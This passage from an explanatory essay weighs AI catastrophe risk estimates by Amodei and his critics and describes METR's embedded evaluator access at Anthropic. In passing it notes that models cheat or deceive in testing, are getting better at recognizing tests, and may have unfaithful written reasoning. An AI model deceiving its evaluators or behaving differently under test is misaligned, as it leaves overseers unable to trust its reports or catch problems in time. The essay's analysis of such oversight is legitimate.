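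Amodei has a reason to rely on current models, which he in September called "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can now watch a model cheat or deceive and try out remedies. The lessons will carry over if later models are built in much the same way. But some won't if automated research produces a very different kind of system, and Amodei says that models are improving much faster than before.

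Lifland disputes Amodei's hope that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. Both claims could be true. Cutting a risk from 40 per cent to 10, for example, would reduce it greatly, but the remaining risk would not be very small. Lifland also notes that Amodei's November essay rarely mentions international coordination, which the project thinks necessary, as if a domestic slowdown might be enough.

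### Can careful work make the risk very small?

The critics' strongest argument is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose that careful developers face a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 50 per cent chance if it is hard. If h is the chance that it is hard, then

risk = 0.5 × h + 0.01 × (1 − h)

If there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is hard, the risk is about 11 per cent, however careful everyone is. For the risk to be 2 per cent, that chance would have to be about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. Anyone who says careful work can make the risk very small must be almost certain that alignment isn't hard, and no experiment so far justifies that much confidence.

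Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that it comes from rolling "grim cosmic dice", which amounts to denying that the 50 per cent in the formula is fixed. If developers who faced a hard problem noticed in time and stopped nine times out of ten, the 50 per cent would fall to 5 per cent, and the total risk, with h still at 20 per cent, would fall to about 1.8 per cent.

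That is a serious answer, but it relies on developers noticing the problem and then stopping. Newer models are better at recognizing tests, and Pachocki trusts their written reasoning less than he used to, so noticing may get harder just as it becomes more important. Stopping is hard when rivals don't. Mowshowitz, who calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build much stronger AI safely, or why it would find out in time if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Amodei's stated objections to a pause, which include the benefits of AI and the fear that authoritarian states would build it first, don't make clear whether he would.

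Greenblatt's 40 per cent, like Amodei's "very small", is one informed person's judgement about something that has never happened, and an optimist can reasonably object that not knowing how hard the problem is doesn't justify a high number either. But the two errors would not be equally serious. If Greenblatt is wrong and people listen to him, they get the benefits of AI some years later. That is a serious loss for those who die of diseases it would have cured, and Amodei has said that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is wrong, the loss could be permanent. His claim that good choices can make the risk very small is best read as a goal, which he may reach, but he hasn't yet given outsiders a reason to expect it.

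### What the leaders know that outsiders don't

Lab leaders can see models that the public can't, and they know how quickly training methods are improving, how the company divides its computing power, and what its researchers expect of the next model. METR's investigation shows how much this inside information matters. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff surveys, spending on agents, and forecasts of a future model's results. It also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide information.

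According to Zvi Mowshowitz, most of METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR estimated about 2 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Outsiders who saw the private evidence therefore moved towards the leaders' view, which is the best support so far for the leaders' claims about speed.

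A sceptic can answer that a report of rapidly improving models doesn't hurt a company that is about to sell shares, and that METR depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. But METR thought that the Anthropic risk report it reviewed in May overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it completely, and that Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up. A company using its official reports to advertise its power would have been more likely to exaggerate.

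Embedded evaluators could make such checks routine. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its findings without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

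These terms are much better than those for the investigation METR published in November, which began before the new arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact anything it liked from that report, and it is not clear whether the narrower list would have allowed it to remove as much.

The evaluators could test several claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. They could check announced pauses and compare researchers' private forecasts for a new model with what it did and with what the chief executive was telling the public at the time. By talking to senior staff every day, they might also learn whether Coxon was right that executives sound more frightened in private, though they would have to report this without betraying confidences.

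Karpf doubts that this will work without a law. Bank supervisors have power because governments put them there and can fine the bank, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also expects evaluators to apply for jobs at the company eventually, because they sit beside engineers who earn several times as much. METR takes no payment from the labs, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that it is still independent, but sharing an office with the people they judge can also influence evaluators. Six major companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, but most of the close access so far has been at Anthropic.

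Evaluators can check how fast a company is moving and whether it keeps its word. They will have much more trouble judging how hard it is to align a model far more capable than any that exists, which is where Amodei and Greenblatt disagree, because no lab has records that show this. Even Pachocki, who can see everything OpenAI has, has no theory of generalization that would settle the question. The leaders' private knowledge therefore gives them less of an advantage in judging the size of the danger than in judging the speed of progress.
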